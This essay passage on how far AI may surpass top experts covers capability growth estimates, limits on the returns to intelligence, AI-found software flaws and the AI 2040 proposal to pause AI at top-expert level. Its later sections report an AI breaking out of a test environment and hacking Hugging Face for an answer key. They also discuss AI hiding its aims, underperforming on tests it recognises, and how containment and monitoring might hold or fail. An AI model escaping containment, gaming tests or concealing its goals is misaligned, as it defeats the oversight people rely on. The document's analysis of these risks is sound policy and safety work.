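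Nearly all of this evidence comes from within the human range, much of it from student exams. A rough check against professionals gives a lower figure. On a virology test, AI models rose from the 43rd percentile of experts in mid-2023 to the 94th in April 2025. That is about 0.9 SDs a year, or about 0.75 SDs for each tenfold rise at Greenblatt's growth rate. If each tenfold rise added 0.8 SDs instead of 1.2, the AI in the table would end up about 4 SDs above the best person. If each added 3 SDs, it would end up 17 SDs above.

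The difference between 4 and 6 SDs matters for safety. Greenblatt expects that methods like today's would not let people control AI at 6 SDs running in such numbers and at such speed. He thinks control might just barely be possible at 4 SDs, with strict limits on speed and copies and a great deal of human auditing.

He also suggests a method that doesn't rely on effective compute. Suppose AI takes two years to get from the level of a median researcher at an AI company to that of the best few, a gap of about 3 SDs, and then makes five years' worth of progress in one year. It should improve by another 2.5 times that gap, or 7.5 SDs. If AI instead crossed the first gap in one year while speeding up research threefold, that gap took three years' worth of progress, and the next five years' worth should add only about 5 SDs. These inputs are only examples, but a company could replace them with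 measurements once its AI has crossed the first gap.

### The marginal return to intelligence

An AI 6 standard deviations above the best scientist might still have to wait three months for a mouse to grow. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes this problem using the economic idea of marginal returns. When an air force has run out of planes, for example, the marginal return to more pilots is close to zero. Amodei thinks people should ask the same about intelligence, meaning how much being smarter helps with a task and how soon. He names five things that can limit the return, some of which greater ability can get around in time.

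| Limit | Example | Possible way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on cells and animals take a fixed time | Learn from cell cultures what used to require live animals |
| Missing data | Physicists can't tell which theory of particles is right | Build a bigger particle accelerator sooner |
| Complexity | The paths of three orbiting bodies are chaotic | Very little |
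| People and laws | Clinical trials have legal requirements | Improve the trials, or the science behind them |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

Experiments limit speed much more than they limit ability. Suppose a drug project needs n rounds of experiments, one after another, and each takes t months of waiting and w months of human thought and planning. With an AI that thinks s times as fast as a person,

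time = n(t + w/s)

| Who runs the project (t = 3, w = 9) | Rounds | Months |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 120 |
| AI at 50 times human speed | 10 | 32 |
| AI at 200 times human speed | 10 | 30 |
| More able AI at 50 times human speed | 5 | 16 |

Going from 50 to 200 times human speed, as in Greenblatt's estimate, saves less than two months, while learning twice as much from each round saves 16 months. Running more copies of the AI doesn't shorten this project, but the extra copies can work on other projects at the same time.

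Amodei thinks greater intelligence would speed up biology a lot. He argues that a few discoveries, such as gene editing with CRISPR, drive most of the field's progress, and that the same few people often make them, which suggests that they depend more on skill than on luck. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. He guesses that powerful AI would make such discoveries at least ten times as fast and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years of progress into one year, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

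Greater ability can even shorten the clinical trials that the law requires, by producing drugs that work better. Trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes many patients. The number of patients needed is roughly proportional to 1/(effect size)², so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many.

Amodei expects AI to keep getting smarter after it passes the best people, but thinks this will matter less than people might imagine because limits other than intelligence will then hold back progress. Commenters on his essay object that he doesn't justify his confidence that nobody can find a way around these limits, since AI could put far more thought into each one than humanity ever has. His own examples partly support them. For most of the 25 years before gene editing with CRISPR, biology seemed to lack a tool for it, but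 bacteria already had one that nobody had noticed. However, the commenters' argument applies only to limits that a good idea can remove, and nobody knows in advance which those are.

### Tasks with low ceilings and tasks without a known one

In some tasks, greater ability would add little or nothing. Any careful person can draw against any AI at noughts and crosses, and perfect play at chess may be only slightly better than that of today's programs.

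Forecasting has a ceiling too. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know, an event has a 30% chance of happening. A common scoring method squares the forecast's error, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and no forecaster, however intelligent, can average below 0.21, the score for saying 30%. Someone who says 40% averages 0.22, and someone who knows nothing and says 50% averages 0.25. According to Basis Point Insight, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that many tasks have a high "irreducible error" of this kind, and that AI is therefore unlikely to become superhuman at geopolitical forecasting or persuasion. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that events have already proved these predictions wrong or soon will.

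The floor of 0.21 depends on what the forecaster can know. An AI that reads every shipping record and local newspaper has a lower floor than a person who reads ten articles. More information doesn't help much with chaotic systems, though. If errors grow tenfold every five days, a measurement a thousand times as precise extends the forecast by only 15 days.

Mathematics has no known ceiling, and AI research may be similar for a while. Suppose the AI Futures Project's fourfold gap between the median and the best researcher spans 3 SDs, and every further 3 SDs adds another factor of four. An AI 6 SDs above the best researcher would then get 16 times as much out of an experiment as that person does. Greenblatt warns that the returns could fall off steeply just above the human range, where nobody has any data. But the first AI to exceed everyone would find many ideas that are easy for it and that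 no person could have reached, like the first picker to reach the upper branches of Cunningham and Shetty's apple tree.

### Ordinary work or research?

Even if superhuman researchers are very useful, AI might be worth more in ordinary jobs. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) argues this from past growth. American labour productivity rose by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, and Epoch AI credits research and development with only about 0.4 points of that, or a fifth. About half came from giving workers more equipment and other capital, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. The economy also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. On this view, companies would create the most value by automating ordinary work, because it costs the most. Millions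 of AI copies at the level of a typical worker would be worth more than a few at 6 SDs above the best scientist.

Epoch AI also doubts that research will be automated first. It lists 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judges that reasoning alone is enough for six of them, including only one of the five most important. The others need more, such as laboratory work, equipment or long projects with other people. By the time AI can do all this, it should be able to do most other jobs too.

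AI research needs no laboratory, but it does need compute for experiments. Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, and Epoch AI cites an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If the same figure held for researchers (L) and compute (C), both measured relative to today and given equal weight, then

progress = (½L^(−0.43) + ½C^(−0.43))^(−1/0.43)

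With unlimited researchers and no new chips, the formula's first term disappears and progress is only about five times as fast as today, far below the factor of 20 that Greenblatt and Lifland guess from their three imagined companies. But Epoch AI admits that nobody has a good estimate for AI research, and a figure from factories is a poor substitute. The formula also treats better researchers as more researchers, but better research taste has the same effect as more compute, so the limit of five no longer applies.

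Critics of Epoch AI's argument reply that AI will automate research early, especially AI research. The first AI able to replace office workers may be expensive to run, so companies will use it where salaries are highest. Research is judged by its best attempts, so it rewards exceptional ability and tolerates failure, whereas a surgeon's brilliant operation doesn't make up for a botched one. AI companies also know their own work best, have records of it to train on and face little regulation. The critics have so far been mostly right about AI research, where companies already hand much of the work to AI. The example of the medical scientist is still a good argument against extending this to every kind of research.

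The critics also think that research matters more even if it adds less to growth. A country that automates research on AI, chips and weapons could gain a large military advantage before most of its economy changes. And growth figures leave out much of what people value. A cure for cancer would be worth far more to patients than it would add to GDP. Epoch AI's case is strongest as a prediction of where AI companies will earn their money, but that is weak evidence of which uses will change the world most.

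### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that by May of that year, progress in software security was limited by the speed of checking, reporting and fixing flaws, and no longer by the speed of finding them. The project began in April, when Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws. Anthropic also used the model to search open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

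| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |

In the 164 days between the May and November counts, AI found about 91 candidate flaws a day, people reported 21 and maintainers fixed 3. The share of reported flaws that had been fixed doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number still unfixed tripled from about 1,500 to 4,500. The May figures for reports and fixes come from a copy of Anthropic's dashboard posted on Openwall (2026), and the November figures come from the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

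Anthropic's public ledger shows fewer fixes, but it undercounts them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) lists 217 entries marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and early November, while AI found almost 12,000 more candidate flaws. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that maintainers have released fixes for 629 reported flaws, but only 217 of these have the status "fixed" in the ledger. It also notes that VulnCheck sells data on security flaws.

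Some reported flaws don't need fixing. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 reports he had made public and rated 6 as minor. But a real flaw is dangerous until it is fixed, because another AI may find it. Anthropic will therefore give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws before it publishes them, starting with reports from January 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026). This puts more pressure on maintainers without increasing the number of people available to do the work.

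A merely competent AI that checked reports and wrote reliable patches could greatly increase the number of flaws fixed, while one that found flaws ten times as fast would hardly change it. Over three weeks in spring 2026, companies fixed more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to these companies fixing their own code instead of waiting for volunteers to do it.

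## AI 2040, a proposal to hold AI at the level of top experts

Fixing software flaws, like much else that people want from AI, doesn't require more ability than the best humans have, and AI becomes harder to supervise above that level. One option is therefore to stop there for a while. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommended that the world pause at top-expert-dominating AI for about five years before building superintelligence. Its six authors include Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt.

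The proposal, known as Plan A, is a story that runs from 2027 to 2040. The authors stress that it is a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of it, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the American government always chooses well in the story, while other countries behave as the authors would expect. The figures for the 2030s are the authors' estimates of what would follow, based partly on their own economic model.

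### The deal and the pause

Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a business blog's guide to the scenario, gives these dates from the version online in October.

| Year | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The US and China agree to slow down, declare their AI chips and pause all new training |
| 2030 | Research resumes in public and under inspection |
| 2032 | The economy grows by about 50% in one year |
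| 2035 | AI matches top experts in every field, and companies stop making it more capable |
| 2038 | Alignment has become a science |
| 2040 | People hand some powers to AI, and careful work towards superintelligence begins |

Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in about 2030. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim is to spread the change over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

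The two governments don't trust each other, so the deal depends on inspection. Only a few factories make the most advanced AI chips, and most of the chips are in data centres too large to hide. Companies declare what they have bought and sold, and inspectors check these declarations. By the end of 2029, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. Devices in the data centres then confirm that nobody is secretly training a new model. AI companies have to publish their research, but customers' conversations stay private.

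The countries also try to get most further progress from bigger training runs rather than better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but nobody can recall a leaked algorithm. As a credible deterrent to breaking the deal, the US builds its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China's forces, and China builds its own in Canada. If either country breaks the deal, the other can destroy the compute that the violator has built since the deal began. AI 2040 calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

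The proposal also limits physical growth. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review, quotes a rule that chip and robot production may grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032 the US may have 80 million robots and chips equal to 5 billion H100s. Companies want more than this, so a permit for one robot costs about $200,000.

### Why stop at this level?

The main reason for holding AI at this level is safety research. Kokotajlo said in episode *#253* of the 80,000 Hours podcast that a decade would probably not be enough for people to solve alignment alone, but that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, might plausibly do it in a few years. This is Leike's plan for automated alignment research, but on a far larger scale and with much more time to check the results.

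The AI researchers would have to become trustworthy first. At the start, the companies treat them as possible enemies. The AIs run in guarded data centres whose network connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries monitor them, and people test the defences by trying to break them. Meanwhile, human researchers study the models' internal workings and change their training to make them honest. The AIs take on most of the alignment work only after that, including the design of new systems that people can understand or even prove safe. If this fails, the pause can continue indefinitely.

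Alexander thinks these precautions could contain top-expert AI but not superintelligence. Today's alignment methods are also more likely to work on AI that is not too different from today's. With more capable AI, Kokotajlo worries about failures that no test reveals, because an AI with the wrong aims may realize it should hide them until it is too strong to stop.

Nobody has measured how capable an AI can become before control stops working. Greenblatt guesses that control might just be possible at 4 SDs above the best person, which would leave a margin above the proposed level, but Greenblatt co-wrote the plan. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's AI broke out of its restricted environment and hacked the company Hugging Face in search of an answer key. That AI was not yet at top-expert level in every field. Under the plan, data centres would be much better guarded and developers less hurried,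 but the incident is a reason to doubt that containment is easy even below the proposed level.

AI at this level could also help with defence. Kokotajlo expects well-funded defenders with better AI to beat most criminals and terrorists, though perhaps not those who make biological weapons. In the scenario, lie detectors that work on both people and AIs become reliable in 2037, which makes it much harder for a government to cheat on a treaty. The reviewer of *Plan A by AI 2040* thinks there is about a 70% chance that such lie detectors will be ready in time.

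### Growth, jobs and the citizens' dividend

The American economy grows by about 50% in 2032 and by a little over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039. Measured by value, AI and robots do about 20% of all work in 2032 and 85% in 2035. 80,000 Hours reports that only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. Hamamoto gives a slower decline, from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038. The scenario's several revisions may explain the difference. In either version, most people who now work would have no job within about a decade.

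Americans live on a citizens' dividend, paid from compute and robot permit fees. It starts at $45,000 per adult in 2032 and rises to about $1 million a year by 2035 and $10 million by 2040, in 2025 dollars. Permits are the scarce resource here, in Garicano's sense, and governments share out the proceeds. If each of the 80 million robots needed a $200,000 permit in 2032, the fees would total $16 trillion, or about $60,000 for every American adult. The first dividend is therefore consistent with the scenario's other assumptions, but those could be wrong.

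Many people think these growth forecasts are too high. Hamamoto quotes James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who seriously doubts that the economy could realistically grow by 50% in a year. The reviewer of *Plan A by AI 2040* expects 30 to 60% a year under the restrictions that governments are likely to adopt. Over seven years, growth of 80% a year makes an economy about 61 times as large (1.8^7), while 30% makes it about 6 times as large (1.3^7). Even 30% growth would be unprecedented and could pay for a generous dividend, though far less than $10 million.

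The political problems with the dividend may be harder to solve than the financial ones. People in other countries receive far less, on average $1,200 at first and $9,000 later, which AI 2040 calls a concession to political reality. Kokotajlo warns that governments have less reason to care about citizens whose work they don't need. A dividend replaces lost wages, but not the bargaining power workers get from being able to stop working.

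### The authors' own odds

The authors don't expect governments to adopt the plan. In a comparison that Hamamoto summarizes, five of them put the chance at between 3 and 15%, while 80,000 Hours gives 5 to 20% for Plan A or something like it. All five authors think a race at nearly full speed is the most likely outcome.

| | Plan A | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Time from Automated Coder to AI that could take over | About 6 years | About 1 year |
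| Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | 72% | 25% |
| Chance of a great future | 42% | 10% |
| Chance that it happens (range across five authors) | 3–15% | 25–50% |

Lifland thinks the chance of a takeover would be 28% even if governments adopted Plan A. Kokotajlo mentioned roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe and compared the plan to Russian roulette. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, only in the conclusion that Plan A is much better than a race.

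Plan A can still be worth promoting even though it probably won't happen. By Lifland's estimates, moving one percentage point of probability from the race to Plan A would lower the chance of a takeover by almost half a percentage point.

In the scenario, nothing important happens until the US and China reach a deal. Kokotajlo has already changed his mind about that order. In August he told Lawfare that the US should probably regulate its own companies first, because that may be easier and would make a deal with China more likely.

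### Better algorithms and hidden chips

Plan A restricts what companies do with giant data centres but makes their ideas public. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers would probably find and publish an algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware.

The deal can work despite a small hidden stock of chips only if algorithms improve slowly. Suppose a country hides 1% of the world's AI compute in 2029, and algorithms become twice as efficient every year. If the chips still work ten years later, they can do about ten times as much as all the world's AI chips could in 2029 (0.01 × 2^10 ≈ 10).

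AI 2040 replies that the plan does slow progress in algorithms, because regulators can ban companies from using dangerous ones and a company gains less from discovering a method it has to share. It calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to become dangerous. The commenter points out that many of the most important advances in AI came from researchers who gave their ideas away, so removing the profit may not stop the discoveries.

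Keeping research secret would have its own drawbacks. Kokotajlo thinks it would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant in the discussion noted that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of an extremely efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other finding out. A different version of the plan would restrict chips much more and let algorithms improve. One supporter thinks this version could gain 15 to 30 years.

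Alexander accepts that no such deal can last once a university has enough computing power to train dangerous AI. The objection is therefore convincing against an indefinite pause, but weaker against a five-year pause, provided nobody makes a sudden breakthrough.

### A pause in ability is not a pause in numbers

During the pause, each AI stays at about the same level, but the number of AIs keeps growing. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that this makes a breakdown of the deal much more dangerous. Total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The paper estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, about five times as fast.

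| If the deal breaks down in | Growth in compute | Speed-up | An explosion that would have taken a year takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 5² = 25 | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 5⁴ = 625 | About 14 hours |

A country that cheated might therefore have superintelligence before anyone noticed. The threat to destroy data centres is meant to prevent this, but Davidson doubts that governments would carry it out. Nuclear deterrence works because each side refrains from attacking for fear of retaliation. The same fear would stop China from punishing an American violation, because the US could destroy China's data centres in return. For the punishment to last, the countries would also have to destroy the chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

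As a remedy, Davidson proposes letting very reliable AI systems carry out the attack without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but it would also give AI a power that the pause is meant to withhold until people can trust AI.

The reviewer of *Plan A by AI 2040* replies that speed may not be the main source of danger. By 2040 people would know much more about alignment, which could make even a fast explosion safer. That is a reasonable hope if research goes well, but a deal could break down early, after compute has grown and before alignment has improved much. Davidson still supports the general idea of a slowdown.

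### Stopping lower, or not stopping at all

Davidson would rather limit compute first and let AI improve slowly through better software. The work would then start with less capable AI, and governments could still add chips later if that proved safer. Removing chips later would be much harder, because people won't want to destroy valuable data centres. But gains from software may produce AI whose reasoning is harder to read, and new algorithms leak more easily than chips.

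Others, including Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would prefer a complete and immediate shutdown of AI development. Soares, quoted in thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future yet written but doubts that it would work. He thinks that people working on alignment with AI's help are likely to settle on wrong answers. Even so, he thinks trying Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut AI development down.

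"AI 2040" says that a shutdown might even be better than Plan A, but doesn't recommend one because it predicts that any deal will eventually collapse. If a shutdown collapsed after ten years, the race would resume with little progress on safety, because there would have been no more capable AI to help with alignment. A shutdown would also pay no large dividend, so voters would have less reason to support it. The choice depends mostly on how long a deal would last and how much top-expert AI would help with alignment, and nobody knows either. Stopping at a lower level of AI ability makes more sense if a deal would last a long time and top-expert AI would not help much.

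Critics on the other side complain that any delay means losing lives and wealth. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the authors are "not exactly de-growthers" and that people need to avoid the risks if they want the benefits. Alexander adds that a cure for cancer in 2035 would still be sooner than most people expect. His point is a good reply to someone who thinks the alternative is ordinary economic growth. But someone who expects safe superintelligence in 2030 would still see the delay as losing years of cures, and would have to weigh that loss against the chance that the superintelligence isn't safe.

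The journalist Timothy B. Lee rejects the premise that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. thezvi acknowledges that people who don't expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A, because it imposes heavy burdens to prevent something they don't think will happen.

### Where exactly is the top-expert level?

AI's abilities are uneven, which makes the stopping point hard to define. If companies may continue until AI matches top experts at virtually every task, its weakest abilities determine when they stop, and by then its strongest could be far beyond any person's. AI has already proved theorems that the best mathematicians couldn't, while its research taste may still be worse than a typical researcher's. An AI might be superhuman at hacking or persuasion, the abilities that matter most for containment, for years before it matches top experts at nearly everything.

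A single test could miss this, and so could an average score. It would work better to set a separate limit for each dangerous ability. In Alexander's account, researchers build deliberately misaligned models under extremely strict controls, measure how well the models can hack or manipulate people, and make sure they aren't good enough at it to escape. Regulators could stop further training when any dangerous ability reaches its limit, even if AI is still mediocre at something else. The pause might then start while AI is well below top-expert level in some fields, so AI would benefit research and the economy less.

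Companies would also have a reason to argue about the tests, because a slightly different definition of "top expert" could be worth trillions of dollars. And an AI that recognized a test could do badly on purpose. The proposal relies on inspecting training as well as testing finished models, which helps with both problems, but inspecting training doesn't show how much ability a given run will produce.

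### The British government's scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) also varies the level that AI reaches. It is meant for testing policies, gives no probabilities, and leaves out any action by the British government.

| AI's level in 2030 | Scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn | Limited use, small economic gains, most harms contained |
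| | Open Frontier | Wider use, modest gains, considerable job losses, many harms not contained |
| Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks, better in some fields | Augmented Growth | People stay involved in most tasks, many new jobs, an economic boom |
| | Transformation Economy | AI does most tasks without people, widespread job losses, profits mostly go abroad |
| Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off | Substantial growth, widespread job losses, severe risks from misaligned AI |

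In the two middle scenarios, AI has the same ability but very different effects. The economy booms and many new jobs appear in the scenario where people remain involved and labour markets adapt. In the other, AI works without people, many workers lose their jobs, and foreign companies take most of the profits. This agrees with the economic models, in which autonomy and ownership matter as much as ability.

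The British set has only one scenario at the highest level of AI capability. In it, countries race, companies neglect safety, and things go badly. It closely resembles the future that Plan A is meant to avoid, and the year is the same. Plan A could serve as the missing second scenario, in which AI is just as capable but governments cooperate. That would need far more international agreement than anything in the British set, and the odds given in Plan A suggest that a government should not count on it.

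### Should people ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI?

Plan A's pause ends in about 2040, when people are very confident that AI is aligned and give it the final say over a few critical things, such as nuclear weapons. Elected politicians and other leaders still make everyday policy. The AI's final say is meant to protect people from other people. In Alexander's example, if someone attempts a coup and orders a nuclear launch for no reason, the AI refuses. AI also gradually comes to run so many institutions that people could no longer shut it all down if they wanted to.

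In November 2026 this question caused a public dispute among AI companies. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Axios also cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

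Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. All three companies compete for customers and political support, so none of them is a neutral judge of the others' intentions.

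Amodei's distinction works well for self-driving cars. A passenger gives up the steering wheel for one journey, and a government can still ban the cars if they prove dangerous. It works less well for the nuclear weapons in Plan A, where refusing an order is a single task but also overrules a head of government. A better test may be whether people can take the power back. A hospital that lets AI make diagnoses can return the job to doctors if the results are bad, as long as it still has doctors who can do it. People might be unable to reverse the handover in Plan A, so a mistake about the AI's aims could be permanent. thezvi reports that the handover in Plan A's story is faster than its writers would prefer.
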